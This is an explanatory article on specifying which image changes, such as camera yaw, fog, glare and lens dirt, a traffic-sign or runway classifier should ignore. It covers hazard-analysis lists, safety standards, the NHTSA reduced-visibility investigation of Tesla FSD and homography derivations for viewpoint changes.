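# Manipulation-invariant classification: specifying which image changes a classifier should ignore

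## What it means for a classifier to ignore a change

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A car might use one to label photographs of road signs as "stop" or "speed limit 30". Manipulation-invariant classification requires the label to stay the same when the picture changes in a way that doesn't affect the right answer, for example because the camera has tilted, fog has come in or grit has scratched the lens. This requirement is hard to make precise enough to check, because someone has to specify which changes count, how strong each may get, and who decides what the right answer is.

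### Images, networks and the human standard

Each pixel of a digital colour image holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue, so a 32-by-32-pixel picture of a traffic sign consists of 3,072 numbers. If these numbers are treated as coordinates, the image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The "distance" between two images is the distance between their points in this space.

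Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the array through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. A layer's activations form a vector. The last layer has one unit per class, and the network's label is the class whose unit has the highest activation. Training adjusts the weights in these computations until the network labels a collection of examples correctly.

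*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) posits an idealised function as the standard for correct classification. This human labelling function, $f$, gives every image the class a human observer would assign. The trained network, $N$, approximates $f$ from a finite number of examples. Nobody can write $f$ down, so the only way to find its value for an image is to show people the image and ask them to classify it.

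### Why nobody can write the full specification

Software safety engineering normally starts from a specification, which states what the program must do on every input it may receive. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, assumes that engineers have specified a component's safety requirements completely. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined how much of the standard still applies to machine learning, and asked what the specification for recognising a pedestrian is. People do not seem to hold categories of this kind as lists of necessary and sufficient conditions. They need examples, which is why engineers train such components.

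The training examples cannot replace the missing specification, because they are finite and may not represent what the car will encounter, whereas a specification can cover infinitely many cases. Salay and Czarnecki found that only about half of ISO 26262's verification and testing methods, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one, remain usable without a specification. This is true even if engineers can read and understand the implementation, which they mostly cannot do with a neural network.

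Some networks do have specifications. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark in which a network takes five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, and returns one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it, one of which is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. They could write this property because each input is a meaningful quantity. An image classifier instead takes pixel values, such as the red value of the pixel in row 12, column 20, which have no meaning individually, and no set of ranges on 3,072 such values picks out the stop signs. This problem remains unsolved, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical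 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists the "specification bottleneck" first among its research challenges.

People cannot say what makes an image a stop sign, but they can say that a stop sign remains one when the light dims a little, so they specify that instead. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple example, in which a network that classifies a picture as a dog must also classify every slightly brighter or darker version as a dog. This requirement avoids defining a dog, but it covers only brightness. Contrast, rotation and white balance each need their own requirement, and according to the textbook, one cannot specify everything one wants and has to choose.

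### The general form

All these requirements have the same shape. Let $x$ be the original image. A manipulation $T$ is an operator that takes $x$ together with a manipulation parameter $\theta$, such as an angle or a fog density, and returns the changed image $T(x,\theta)$. Let $\Theta$ be the tolerated range, meaning the values of $\theta$ over which the label has to stay put. Then the requirement is

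$$N(T(x,\theta)) = N(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

The image set of $x$ consists of the images $T(x,\theta)$ for all $\theta$ in $\Theta$. The requirement applies to every image in this set, so an engineer who tests ten values of $\theta$ can refute it by finding a wrong label, but finding none does not establish it.

The term "manipulation" for such operators comes from Huang and colleagues, who define them on a network's internal activations as well as on the image. *Safety verification for deep neural networks* (Kwiatkowska, 2018) explains the motive for them: researchers had been asking for a constant label in some region around an image without specifying how wide the region should be, how to measure its width, or what makes a change acceptable.

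A car's camera takes a photograph $x$ of a stop sign, and the network labels it "stop". The camera might have been pointing slightly to one side, because the mount had shifted or the car was turning. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) work through a case of this kind in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. Their parameter $\theta$ is the yaw angle, by which the camera turns left or right, and it ranges from 0 to 10 degrees. To compute $T(x,\theta)$, they calculate where each new pixel's line of sight meets the original photograph and use the value there. That point rarely falls exactly on a pixel, so they blend the values of the neighbouring pixels. In their example, the new pixel at position (34, 47) takes its value from position (34.4, 53.5) in the original. As the angle grows, the new pixel changes from black to white and then to grey.

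At $\theta = 0$, $T(x,0)$ is $x$ itself. The classifier must output the label "stop" at every angle up to 10 degrees, including fractional angles such as 3.71. Because $\theta$ alone determines how every pixel changes, the set of images is a curve in a space of thousands of dimensions.

### Invariance, correctness and equivariance

The formula compares the network's outputs with each other and does not include $f$. A classifier that returns "stop" for every image therefore satisfies the requirement for any manipulation and any range. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use a constant classifier of this sort to argue that accuracy, sensitivity and invariance are three separate things to control. A more realistic network that mistakes a particular muddy stop sign for a speed limit sign at every angle from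 0 to 10 degrees also satisfies the requirement for that sign over that range.

Getting from invariance to correctness takes two further facts. The network must be right about the original, $N(x) = f(x)$, and the human label must itself hold steady over the range, $f(T(x,\theta)) = f(x)$. Given both, one can chain the equalities:

$$N(T(x,\theta)) = N(x) = f(x) = f(T(x,\theta)),$$

and the network is right on the entire image set. Checking that the network is right about $x$ is easy, since one person can label one photograph. Whether the human label holds steady is a question about people and road signs, and no amount of study of the network will settle it. It also explains why a tolerated range has to end somewhere: turn the camera far enough and the sign has left the frame. Past that point a network that goes on returning "stop" is at fault, and the name for the fault is over-invariance.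 Since agreement with the earlier prediction and agreement with the human label can come apart like this, engineers can measure them separately, as prediction preservation and correctness preservation.

Some outputs should change when the image changes. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) gives the example of an object detector that draws a box around a sign. If the sign moves 5 pixels to the right, the box should too. This property is called equivariance, written $N(T(x,\theta)) = T'(N(x),\theta)$, where $T$ changes the input and $T'$ makes the matching change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which $T'$ does nothing. A single output can combine both properties. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) describes a detector that returns a position, width, height and confidence score for each box. When the image shifts, the position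 should shift with it, while the other numbers should stay the same.

A car that first detects a sign and then classifies the cropped image needs both properties. If the detector's box lags a few pixels behind the sign, the sign will be off-centre in the crop, so the classifier should also ignore small shifts.

### One decision and the average

The requirement is a form of pointwise robustness, which means that the decision on a single image stays the same throughout a stated region around it. Here, that region is the image set. Accuracy is an average over many images, weighted by how often they occur, so a classifier can have high accuracy even if its decisions on individual images are very fragile.

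Huang and colleagues found that small changes to an image could fool a network for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of sign photographs in 43 classes. The network classified a stop sign correctly with confidence 1.0, but a search of about 20 minutes produced a slightly altered version that it classified as a speed limit of 30 with confidence 0.79. Turning a speed limit of 80 into one of 30 took seconds, and the network's confidence in the wrong answer was 0.99. Dashboard-camera pictures of traffic lights gave similar results. Kwiatkowska shows three red lights that a network classified as green after a change to one pixel, on a benchmark where the winning network had 95% accuracy on unseen images. In all these cases, a program searched for the worst change it could find. The results show that accuracy does not imply pointwise robustness, but they don't measure how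 often rain or a loose camera mount would have the same effect.

Pointwise robustness has the opposite weakness, because it covers only one photograph, and the car will never take exactly that photograph again. Ideally, a statement of robustness would cover all the images the car will encounter, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this "data as specification" and objects that the data can be imperfect.

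A classifier with more than one label cannot be robust at every possible image, because it has to switch labels somewhere and the images right beside the switch cannot be robust. In practice, researchers report the share of test images on which the property holds. Durand and colleagues tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible, and could certify its decision under rotations of up to 1 degree for only 1% of the test images. The classifier may also be correct under these rotations for some of the other 99%, because the method checks a somewhat larger set of images than the rotations can produce, and a proof can fail for that reason alone.

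### Why distance in pixels is a poor stand-in

Most work on proving robustness has used a norm ball around $x$, which is defined by pixel values rather than by changes in camera or weather. It contains every image whose pixel values differ from those of $x$ by no more than a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. The $L_\infty$ norm measures this distance as the largest change to any single value, and the $L_2$ norm measures it as the straight-line distance in pixel space. The norm ball also fits the general form above. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) treats it as the special case in which $\theta$ has one component for every pixel value and $T$ adds each component to its pixel value.

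The $\varepsilon$-ball is appealing because it takes one number to specify and, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, nobody could tell the images in it apart. But it is a poor model of what happens to a camera on a car, because it includes changes that don't happen and excludes others that do.

Rotating an image by one degree moves a point $r$ pixels from the centre by about $0.0175\,r$ pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide, a point at the middle of the left or right side moves by about two pixels. If a sharp edge between white paint and a dark background lies across its path, a pixel there can drop from near 255 to near 0. The rotated image is then almost as far from the original in $L_\infty$ distance as any image can be, though a person flipping between the two would barely notice the change. Photographs are full of edges, so this is the normal case. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity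 and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) rotated, scaled and shifted every test image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and none of the results fell inside the norm balls that researchers ordinarily use.

Making the $L_\infty$ ball large enough to cover a change like nightfall would force the classifier to give every image the same label. Suppose nightfall takes the white letters of a stop sign from 230 down to 40. A ball around the daytime image then needs a radius of at least 190 to contain the night image. But a uniform gray image with every pixel value at 128 is within 128 of every image, so it lies in the ball around the stop sign and in a ball of the same size around a speed limit sign. A classifier that is robust on both balls must give both signs the same label as the gray image. The same argument applies to any other pair of images, so only a constant classifier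 is robust on all the balls.

Such a ball also contains images in which each pixel changes independently of its neighbours, producing static that no camera pointed at a road sign could capture. Images of one sign in fading light form a thin curve, while the ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions. Durand and colleagues complain that a ball large enough to contain the real changes gives bounds too loose to prove anything.

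Distance is a poor guide to which changes a classifier should ignore, even at small radii, so choosing a middling radius doesn't solve the problem. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) compares two altered photographs, both at the same $L_2$ distance from their originals. One alteration is invisible and the other changes what the picture shows. This will happen in any collection that contains small objects, such as a distant stop sign, because covering a small object moves the image only a short distance from the original.

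*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends norm balls. It rightly points out that one popular alternative, using a second trained model to judge whether two images look alike, is worse because an attacker may fool both models at once, which would make the certificate worthless. It also grants that the rotations of an image do not form a norm ball, and notes that researchers handle this by bounding the rotation parameters $\theta$ instead of the pixel changes. For the stop sign, the limit becomes "up to 10 degrees of yaw" instead of "up to 8 levels per pixel", and someone who knows how the camera is mounted in the car can say whether 10 degrees is enough.

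## Listing the changes a deployed system will meet

The 10 degrees of yaw in the stop-sign example came from a demonstration. For a real car, an engineer has to find out which changes will appear in the camera's images before anyone can set a range for each. The natural place to start is the conditions in which the manufacturer intends the car to drive.

### Stating the conditions of use

Engineers call these stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer might declare that its system works on motorways and main roads, day and night, in rain but not in snow, and in fog as long as a driver can see 100 metres. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, gives a common vocabulary for such declarations. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (road type, lanes, junctions), environmental conditions (weather, airborne particles, light) and dynamic elements (other traffic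 and the vehicle's own motion).

Road type matters for a camera. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small networks to steer a simulated car on a highway loop and on an urban arterial road with tighter corners. They counted these as two ODDs and warned that results from the two were likely to disagree. Signs also differ by road type. Motorway signs are large, often hang overhead and pass quickly, while a city sign may be small, turned away from the car and half hidden behind a parked van.

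Some limits on the manipulations follow from the ODD. A car travelling at 30 metres per second moves 30 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so the top speed limits how much motion blur the classifier has to handle. The 100-metre rule similarly limits fog density. But a description of roads and weather omits many other causes of image changes, such as dirt on the lens, an ageing sensor or heavy file compression. Finding those requires tracing the path of the light from the scene through the lens to the sensor, and then the processing that turns the sensor's signal into an image file.

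### Following the light to the camera

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues turned this into a procedure in *CV-HAZOP*. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability analysis, is a method long used in the chemical industry to search a system for things that can go wrong. The analysts split the system into parts, list the parameters that describe each part, and pair each parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For each pair, they ask what the deviation would mean and what harm it could do. In a chemical plant, pairing "no" with the flow in a pipe might lead them to consider a blocked valve.

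Zendel and colleagues applied this to computer vision by treating a vision system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, bounces off objects (perhaps several times) and reaches a camera, which converts it to digital data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at every step. The model has seven locations: light source, medium, single object, several objects interacting, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Each location has its own parameters, which for the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.

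The seven locations have 52 parameters in total, and pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Seven of the guide words are standard, and the rest deal with space ("where else", "in front of") and time ("faster", "early"). Some combinations make no sense and others have several meanings, so the analysts ended up with 947 meaningful entries. In a short account of the project, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say the work took nine experts one year.

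In one entry, the location is the light source, the parameter is intensity and the guide word is "more". The meaning is that the light shines more strongly than expected, the consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is overexposure of the lit objects. The guide words are more useful for less obvious entries, such as "where else" applied to the aperture, the opening that lets light into the camera. In that entry, reflections between the lenses cast an image of the aperture's outline onto the picture, and the algorithm may mistake it for an object. An engineer who started from a list of weather types would be unlikely to think of this.

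### Keeping the changes that can cause harm

Most entries will not apply to a given task. To shorten the list, Zendel and colleagues have evaluators write down what the algorithm is for and the conditions it must work under, which for a car are largely its operational design domain (ODD). The evaluators then check, for each entry, whether the situation can arise and whether the hazard would affect the task, and they reword entries that are too general to use.

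Six experts did this for stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras. They judged 552 of the 947 entries irrelevant and 289 relevant, and could not decide the remaining 106 from the existing test images. They then marked the areas of test images that contained a listed hazard and ran six stereo algorithms. For every algorithm and all three test collections, error rates were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the marked areas as over the whole images. The experts were therefore mostly right about what is difficult, although the figures for street scenes are less reliable because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances often failed in the same difficult spots.

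Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used the checklist in the opposite direction, to find out which of their existing image transformations mattered for safety. By their count the checklist had 1,470 entries, and they kept 954. They dropped the entries about the algorithm, because those change the program rather than the image, as well as the entries about the number of observers and everything to do with time. Zendel and colleagues always meant the list to grow, and it has over 1,000 entries according to the later dissertation *test data for dependable computer vision applications*. One entry can also hold several hazards, so the two totals may not count the same thing.

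Hu and colleagues decide whether a transformation belongs on the list by asking where in the imaging chain it acts, which parameter it changes, and which guide word describes the change. Defocus blur acts on the observer and changes its focus, which matches checklist entry 1018, so it stays. They took 50 transformations from Albumentations, a software library for altering images, and ImageNet-C, a robustness benchmark, and 45 of them passed. They then removed every transformation without a continuous range of strengths, because a change that is either present or absent, such as a mirror flip, has no range to set. Several of the remaining 31 matched the same checklist entry, so they picked one per entry and ended with eight: shifts in the red, green and blue values, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. They measured how much of each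 change people can tolerate.

Only the step from 50 to 45 is about safety. The cuts to 31 and then to eight made the experiment manageable. If the 31 transformations do fall on eight entries, the two libraries together offered a continuous transformation for fewer than 1% of the 954 hazards that Hu and colleagues considered relevant to images. Picking one transformation per entry also assumes that the others on the same entry would affect a network similarly, which nobody can know without testing them.

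### What the standards ask for

Carmakers need a list of this kind for regulatory reasons too. ISO 26262, whose reliance on complete specifications Salay and Czarnecki criticised, deals mainly with faults, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that occur without a malfunction. It centres on triggering conditions, which are circumstances in a driving scenario that set off a hazardous reaction. One example is low sun that hides a stop sign from the camera, even though the camera and the network are both working as designed. Under the standard, developers search for such conditions, judge whether the system's response to each one is acceptable, and keep reducing the number of undiscovered hazardous scenarios.

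ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the safety argument to AI components in road vehicles. Ghalan and colleagues argue that ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO 8800 all assume someone can list what might go wrong, and that this is hardest to do for the networks that drive best. ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proof) to assess the robustness of neural networks in any industry. A proof applies to a set of inputs that someone has described mathematically, so the list of changes has to exist before the standard is useful.

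In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define an ODD for the machine-learning component itself, in addition to the operating conditions of the system around it. This separation is sensible for a camera, because an aircraft may be cleared to land in light rain, but the component's ODD has to specify how light rain changes the image. EASA also asks for evidence that a trained model's output stays stable under small changes to its input.

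None of these documents contains a finished list for a sign classifier. The engineer still has to write one.

### A list for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose the ODD is the one above, which covers motorways and main roads, day and night, rain but no snow, and visibility of at least 100 metres. Applying the guide words to each stage of the imaging chain gives a first list of changes.

| Location | Guide word | Change in the photograph | Manipulation parameter |
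|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Less | Dusk dims the sign | Light level |
| Light source | Where else | Low sun shines into the lens | Height and bearing of the sun |
| Medium | Less | Fog washes out the contrast | Visibility in metres |
| Medium | More | Rain or dust crosses the view | Density of drops or particles |
| Object | Less | Old paint has faded | Remaining contrast of the lettering |
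| Objects | In front of | A branch covers part of the sign | Share of the sign covered |
| Camera optics and mount | Where else | The camera points to one side | Yaw, pitch and roll in degrees |
| Camera optics and mount | As well as | Grit or a scratch marks the lens | Position, width and opacity of the mark |
| Camera electronics | Less | The exposure is too short | Exposure time |
| Camera electronics | More | The sensor adds noise at night | Noise level |

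The table omits snow because the ODD excludes it. Otherwise, snow would appear in the medium rows and as a change to the sign itself. The last column lists parameters because a change without one can't become a requirement of the form $N(T(x,\theta)) = N(x)$. The parameter also indicates where to find the relevant information. For example, weather records show how often visibility drops to 100 metres, and the camera mount's designers know how far it can slip.

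Some rows cover several changes. Durand and colleagues describe a camera's movement with six numbers, three for rotation and three for position, and they also include uncertainty about where the sign stands. Their method assumes that nothing comes between the camera and the sign as the viewpoint moves, so a branch blocking the sign needs a separate row from camera movement.

The harm filter removes few rows here, because every change in the table can plausibly turn one label into another, but it does set priorities. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign can cause a collision, while confusing two parking signs will usually lead only to a fine. The engineer also has to watch for rows where the right answer can change. A branch across the rim of a speed limit sign doesn't change the answer, but if the branch covers the first digit, even a person can't tell 30 from 80.

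### The same procedure for a runway and for a production line

For a camera on an aircraft approaching a runway, the locations stay the same but nearly every row changes. Aircraft bank in turns, so a rolled horizon is normal, whereas on a car it suggests a broken mount. In a crosswind the pilot points the nose into the wind, so several degrees of yaw are normal too. The camera sees the runway at a shallow angle, from kilometres away down to a few hundred metres. At night the contrast reverses, with the edge lamps bright and the surface dark. Tyre rubber also builds up on the markings.

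The medium matters far more, because the light passes through so much more of it. A uniform haze that lets through 99% of the light over 50 metres, about the distance at which a car might recognise a sign, would be too faint for anyone in the car to notice. Over 3 kilometres the same haze lets through $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. A fog range copied from the car's list would therefore be wrong even if the weather were identical.

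When fog is thick enough, the right answer for Durand and colleagues' runway classifier changes to "not visible", and a classifier that ignored the fog would get it wrong. This is less of a problem for the sign classifier.

In surface inspection, a fixed camera in a factory photographs metal parts as they pass, and a classifier sorts them into good and defective. The factory controls the light source, so the engineer lists ageing lamps instead of dusk and low sun, unless there is a skylight. The medium is a short stretch of air, perhaps with some oil mist in it. The only camera movement is vibration, but a round part can arrive on the belt turned to any angle, so the classifier must tolerate the full 360 degrees of rotation, which is never necessary for a stop sign.

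For machined metal, most of the list is in the object rows, which had few entries for the road sign. Some batches of steel are shinier than others, and a film of oil changes how the metal reflects light. CV-HAZOP has an entry for an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, whose highlights distort recognition. This is probably the main concern here, though a minor one for road signs. The classifier also has to find scratches on the part, whereas on the car it had to ignore scratches on the lens.

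### How lists go wrong

Zendel and colleagues looked for their 289 relevant stereo hazards in three standard test collections. KITTI, which consists of street scenes recorded from a car, contained the most, with 76, or about a quarter. Two editions of Middlebury, which shows indoor scenes, contained 57 and 34. Many of the missing hazards had familiar causes, such as several light sources at once, the medium, or the sensor. Two years later, in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel (2017) examined five stereo collections and listed test cases that none of them covered.

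Filtering a list of image changes can cause an omission just as easily as a poor dataset can. Hu and colleagues removed the entries about time because a transformation of a single image cannot show change over time. That is reasonable for blur and contrast. But many electronic speed limit signs use LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see, and a camera with a short exposure can catch some of them while they are off. The photograph then shows a sign with part of its number missing. An engineer who applied the same filter to a list for a car would remove this entry because its cause involves time, even though the damage appears in a single image.

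The name of a condition can also be a poor guide to how much it changes the images. When Ghalan and colleagues compared fog, night and low sun, low sun changed the images most on their arterial road, although it sounds the mildest. The terrain put the whole road in shadow and the simulator left the headlights off, whereas at night the headlights lit the road. An engineer who had ranked the conditions by how alarming they sound, and dropped the last one to save time, would have dropped the worst. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that their method could not represent, so its absence from their list does not mean it was shown to be harmless.

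Conditions that occur together are harder to deal with. Low sun may be tolerable with a clean lens, and a dirty lens may be tolerable under a cloudy sky. When low sun strikes a dirty lens, each speck scatters light across the picture, and the sign can disappear behind the glare. In symbols, let $T_1$ be the low sun with parameter $\theta_1$ and $T_2$ the dirt with parameter $\theta_2$. The combined manipulation is

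$$T(x,(\theta_1,\theta_2)) = T_2(T_1(x,\theta_1),\theta_2).$$

Checking the classifier with $\theta_2$ at zero and then with $\theta_1$ at zero covers only two edges of a rectangle of possible values, and the problems occur inside it, where both are nonzero. The order of the operators also matters, and it follows the imaging chain because light crosses the air before it reaches the lens. Even this formula oversimplifies the problem, because $T_2$ must take the sun's position into account. A dirt operator that only pastes dark spots onto the picture can't produce the glare, whatever is applied before it.

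The ten rows of the table make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so nobody will check them all with equal care. The conditions are not independent, so the engineer can't find the likely combinations by multiplying their separate probabilities, and has to ask which conditions share a cause. On a winter morning, for example, the sun is low, the road is wet and the spray from the lorry in front has salt in it.

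Copying a list from a benchmark has most of these faults. Hu and colleagues reasonably started with existing libraries, because they wanted to show that a method works. But none of their eight transformations moves the camera, covers part of the object or adds sun glare, which are three of the ten rows for the traffic sign. A carmaker who adopted those eight as its list would have no requirement for a camera that has slipped on its mount.

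### Glare, fog and dust on American roads

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has spent two years on a case of this sort involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD relies on cameras alone to sense the road and requires the driver to stay attentive. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. In October 2024, after reports of four crashes, NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in reduced visibility.

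On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then it had nine crashes on file, one of them fatal, and was about to examine six more incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software in the crashes it reviewed did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants (fog or dust, for example), or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla has since developed an update, and NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

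Nobody outside Tesla knows what was on its list of conditions, so the case does not prove that the list was incomplete. Glare and fog are common, and Tesla had built software for degraded cameras years earlier. The alleged defect is that this software failed to recognise the conditions and warn the driver in time. For a classifier, someone therefore has to list "fog" and also decide up to what density the label must stay correct, and the car has to detect when the fog exceeds that density.

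In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for almost exactly this. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside the definition, since the car has wipers and headlights. This rule is useful for drawing up a list because it makes each entry depend on the equipment as well as the weather. NHTSA asks Tesla to report how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and to give the severity of each condition in measurable terms such as fog density or visibility range.

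Tesla had until August 12 to respond, according to *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), in which the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 summarizes American reporting. The article also explains that an engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The investigation was still going on when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it after a crash in California on October 13, 2026. The driver said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

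The July letter also asks Tesla to sort visibility conditions into those the system recognises and drives through, those it recognises and responds to by handing control back to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. Tesla can fill in the last group only from evidence that did not come from the system, such as crash records. It has told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying these crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes that some may have gone unreported as a result.

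## Viewpoint and camera movement as operators

The traffic-sign table lists yaw, pitch and roll as the parameters for a camera that points to one side. To turn these parameters into a requirement, an engineer needs the operator that produces the changed photograph from the original. For a flat object like a road sign, that operator is a single 3 by 3 matrix. Solid objects are harder because a photograph of the front doesn't show the back.

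### From each new pixel back to the original

The obvious way to move a picture is to take each original pixel and put it in its new place. This leaves holes. If the picture doubles in width and height, three quarters of the new pixels receive nothing. Programs therefore work backwards: for each pixel $p$ of the new image, they calculate which position in the original it should come from. If the matrix $H$ carries original positions to new ones, the operator is

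$$T(x,\theta)[p] = I_x\!\left(H_\theta^{-1}\,p\right),$$

where $I_x(q)$ is the value of the original image at position $q$.

When that position falls between pixels, as (34.4, 53.5) did in the stop-sign example, $I_x$ has to interpolate. The common method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. Here the weights are 0.3 for (34, 53), 0.2 for (35, 53), 0.3 for (34, 54) and 0.2 for (35, 54).

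Some positions fall outside the original photograph, so the program has to fill those pixels itself, which engineers call padding. Durand and colleagues compare several kinds, including plain black, copies of the nearest edge pixel and a mirror image of the picture's border. Mirroring looks the most natural on their traffic sign, but all of these add content the camera didn't record, and the choice can affect how many decisions a proof covers. A carmaker can often avoid the problem because the sign occupies a small part of the camera's full frame. If the engineer transforms the full frame before cropping the sign, real surroundings fill most of the gaps.

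### The basic matrices

A 2 by 2 matrix can rotate or stretch a picture but can't shift it, since it always leaves the origin where it is. The standard remedy is to write a position $(u,v)$ as three numbers, $(u,v,1)$, and to use 3 by 3 matrices. With $u$ measured to the right of the image centre and $v$ measured downwards, the matrices for translation, rotation, scale and shear are

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&a\\0&1&b\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad
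\begin{bmatrix}\cos\alpha&-\sin\alpha&0\\\sin\alpha&\cos\alpha&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad
\begin{bmatrix}s&0&0\\0&s&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad
\begin{bmatrix}1&k&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first moves the picture $a$ pixels right and $b$ down. The second turns it clockwise by $\alpha$, the third enlarges it by a factor of $s$, and the fourth slides each row sideways in proportion to its height in the picture. To map backwards, the program uses the inverse, which replaces $a$ and $b$ by $-a$ and $-b$, $\alpha$ by $-\alpha$, $s$ by $1/s$ and $k$ by $-k$.

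Products of these matrices are called affine. Their bottom row is always $(0,0,1)$, and they keep parallel lines parallel. When a camera views a square sign from one side, the sign's top and bottom edges are not parallel in the image, because the nearer side looks taller than the farther one. Representing this effect requires changing the bottom row too.

### Deriving the homography for a flat sign

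Let $X$ be the position of a point on the sign in metres, measured from the first camera. The sign is flat, so all its points satisfy

$$n^\top X + d = 0.$$

Here $n$ is a vector of length one at right angles to the sign, and the size of $d$ is the distance from the camera to the sign's plane. Now the camera moves. The same point, measured from the new camera, is at

$$X' = RX + t,$$

where the 3 by 3 matrix $R$ describes how the camera has turned and the vector $t$ how it has shifted. (Strictly, $t$ is the old camera's position as measured from the new one.)

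The plane's equation can be rearranged to $-n^\top X/d = 1$. Multiplying $t$ by 1 changes nothing, so

$$X' = RX - \frac{t\,n^\top X}{d} = \left(R - \frac{t\,n^\top}{d}\right)X.$$

The last step is to convert metres to pixels. In an idealised camera without lens distortion, a point $X=(X_1,X_2,X_3)$, with $X_3$ its depth, appears $fX_1/X_3$ pixels to the right of the image centre and $fX_2/X_3$ below it. The number $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The camera matrix $K$ holds this rule:

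$$K=\begin{bmatrix}f&0&x_c\\0&f&y_c\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},$$

with $(x_c,y_c)$ the pixel coordinates of the centre. The original pixel is $p_0 = KX$ and the new one is $p = KX'$, in both cases after dividing by the third component. Substituting gives the homography that Durand and colleagues use:

$$p = Hp_0, \qquad H = K\left(R - \frac{t\,n^\top}{d}\right)K^{-1}.$$

Some textbooks write the plane as $n^\top X = d$, which changes the minus to a plus. If $d$ is zero, the camera lies in the plane of the sign and sees it edge-on, so there is no picture to transform.

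The formula reduces to the basic matrices in special cases. Suppose a sign faces the camera squarely from 20 metres and $f$ is 1,000 pixels. Sliding the camera 20 centimetres sideways translates the sign's image by $1000 \times 0.2/20 = 10$ pixels. Driving 4 metres closer instead enlarges it by a factor of $20/16 = 1.25$.

The same movements change the image of a runway differently, because the camera looks along the runway's surface rather than straight at it. Durand and colleagues show that for a level camera above flat ground, a sideways movement is a shear, with each row shifting in proportion to its distance from the horizon. A change of height stretches the image along one axis. Moving forward requires the full homography, not just a zoom. An engineer who replaced "the aircraft is 5 metres closer" with a 3% enlargement would therefore test the wrong set of images.

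### A yaw of 5 degrees

When the camera turns without changing position, $t$ is zero and the formula reduces to $H = KRK^{-1}$. This no longer depends on the plane, so it is correct for the whole scene, flat or not. The camera still receives the same rays of light but records them at different places in the image.

For a turn to the right by an angle $\psi$, with positions measured from the image centre, the inverse mapping works out as

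$$u_0 = f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + u\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - u\sin\psi},\qquad
v_0 = \frac{f\,v}{f\cos\psi - u\sin\psi}.$$

Take $\psi = 5°$, $f = 1000$, and the new pixel 100 to the right of the centre and 100 below it. The sine of 5 degrees is 0.08716 and the cosine 0.99619, so the shared denominator is $996.19 - 8.72 = 987.48$. Then

$$u_0 = 1000\times\frac{87.16+99.62}{987.48} \approx 189.1,\qquad
v_0 = \frac{1000\times 100}{987.48}\approx 101.3.$$

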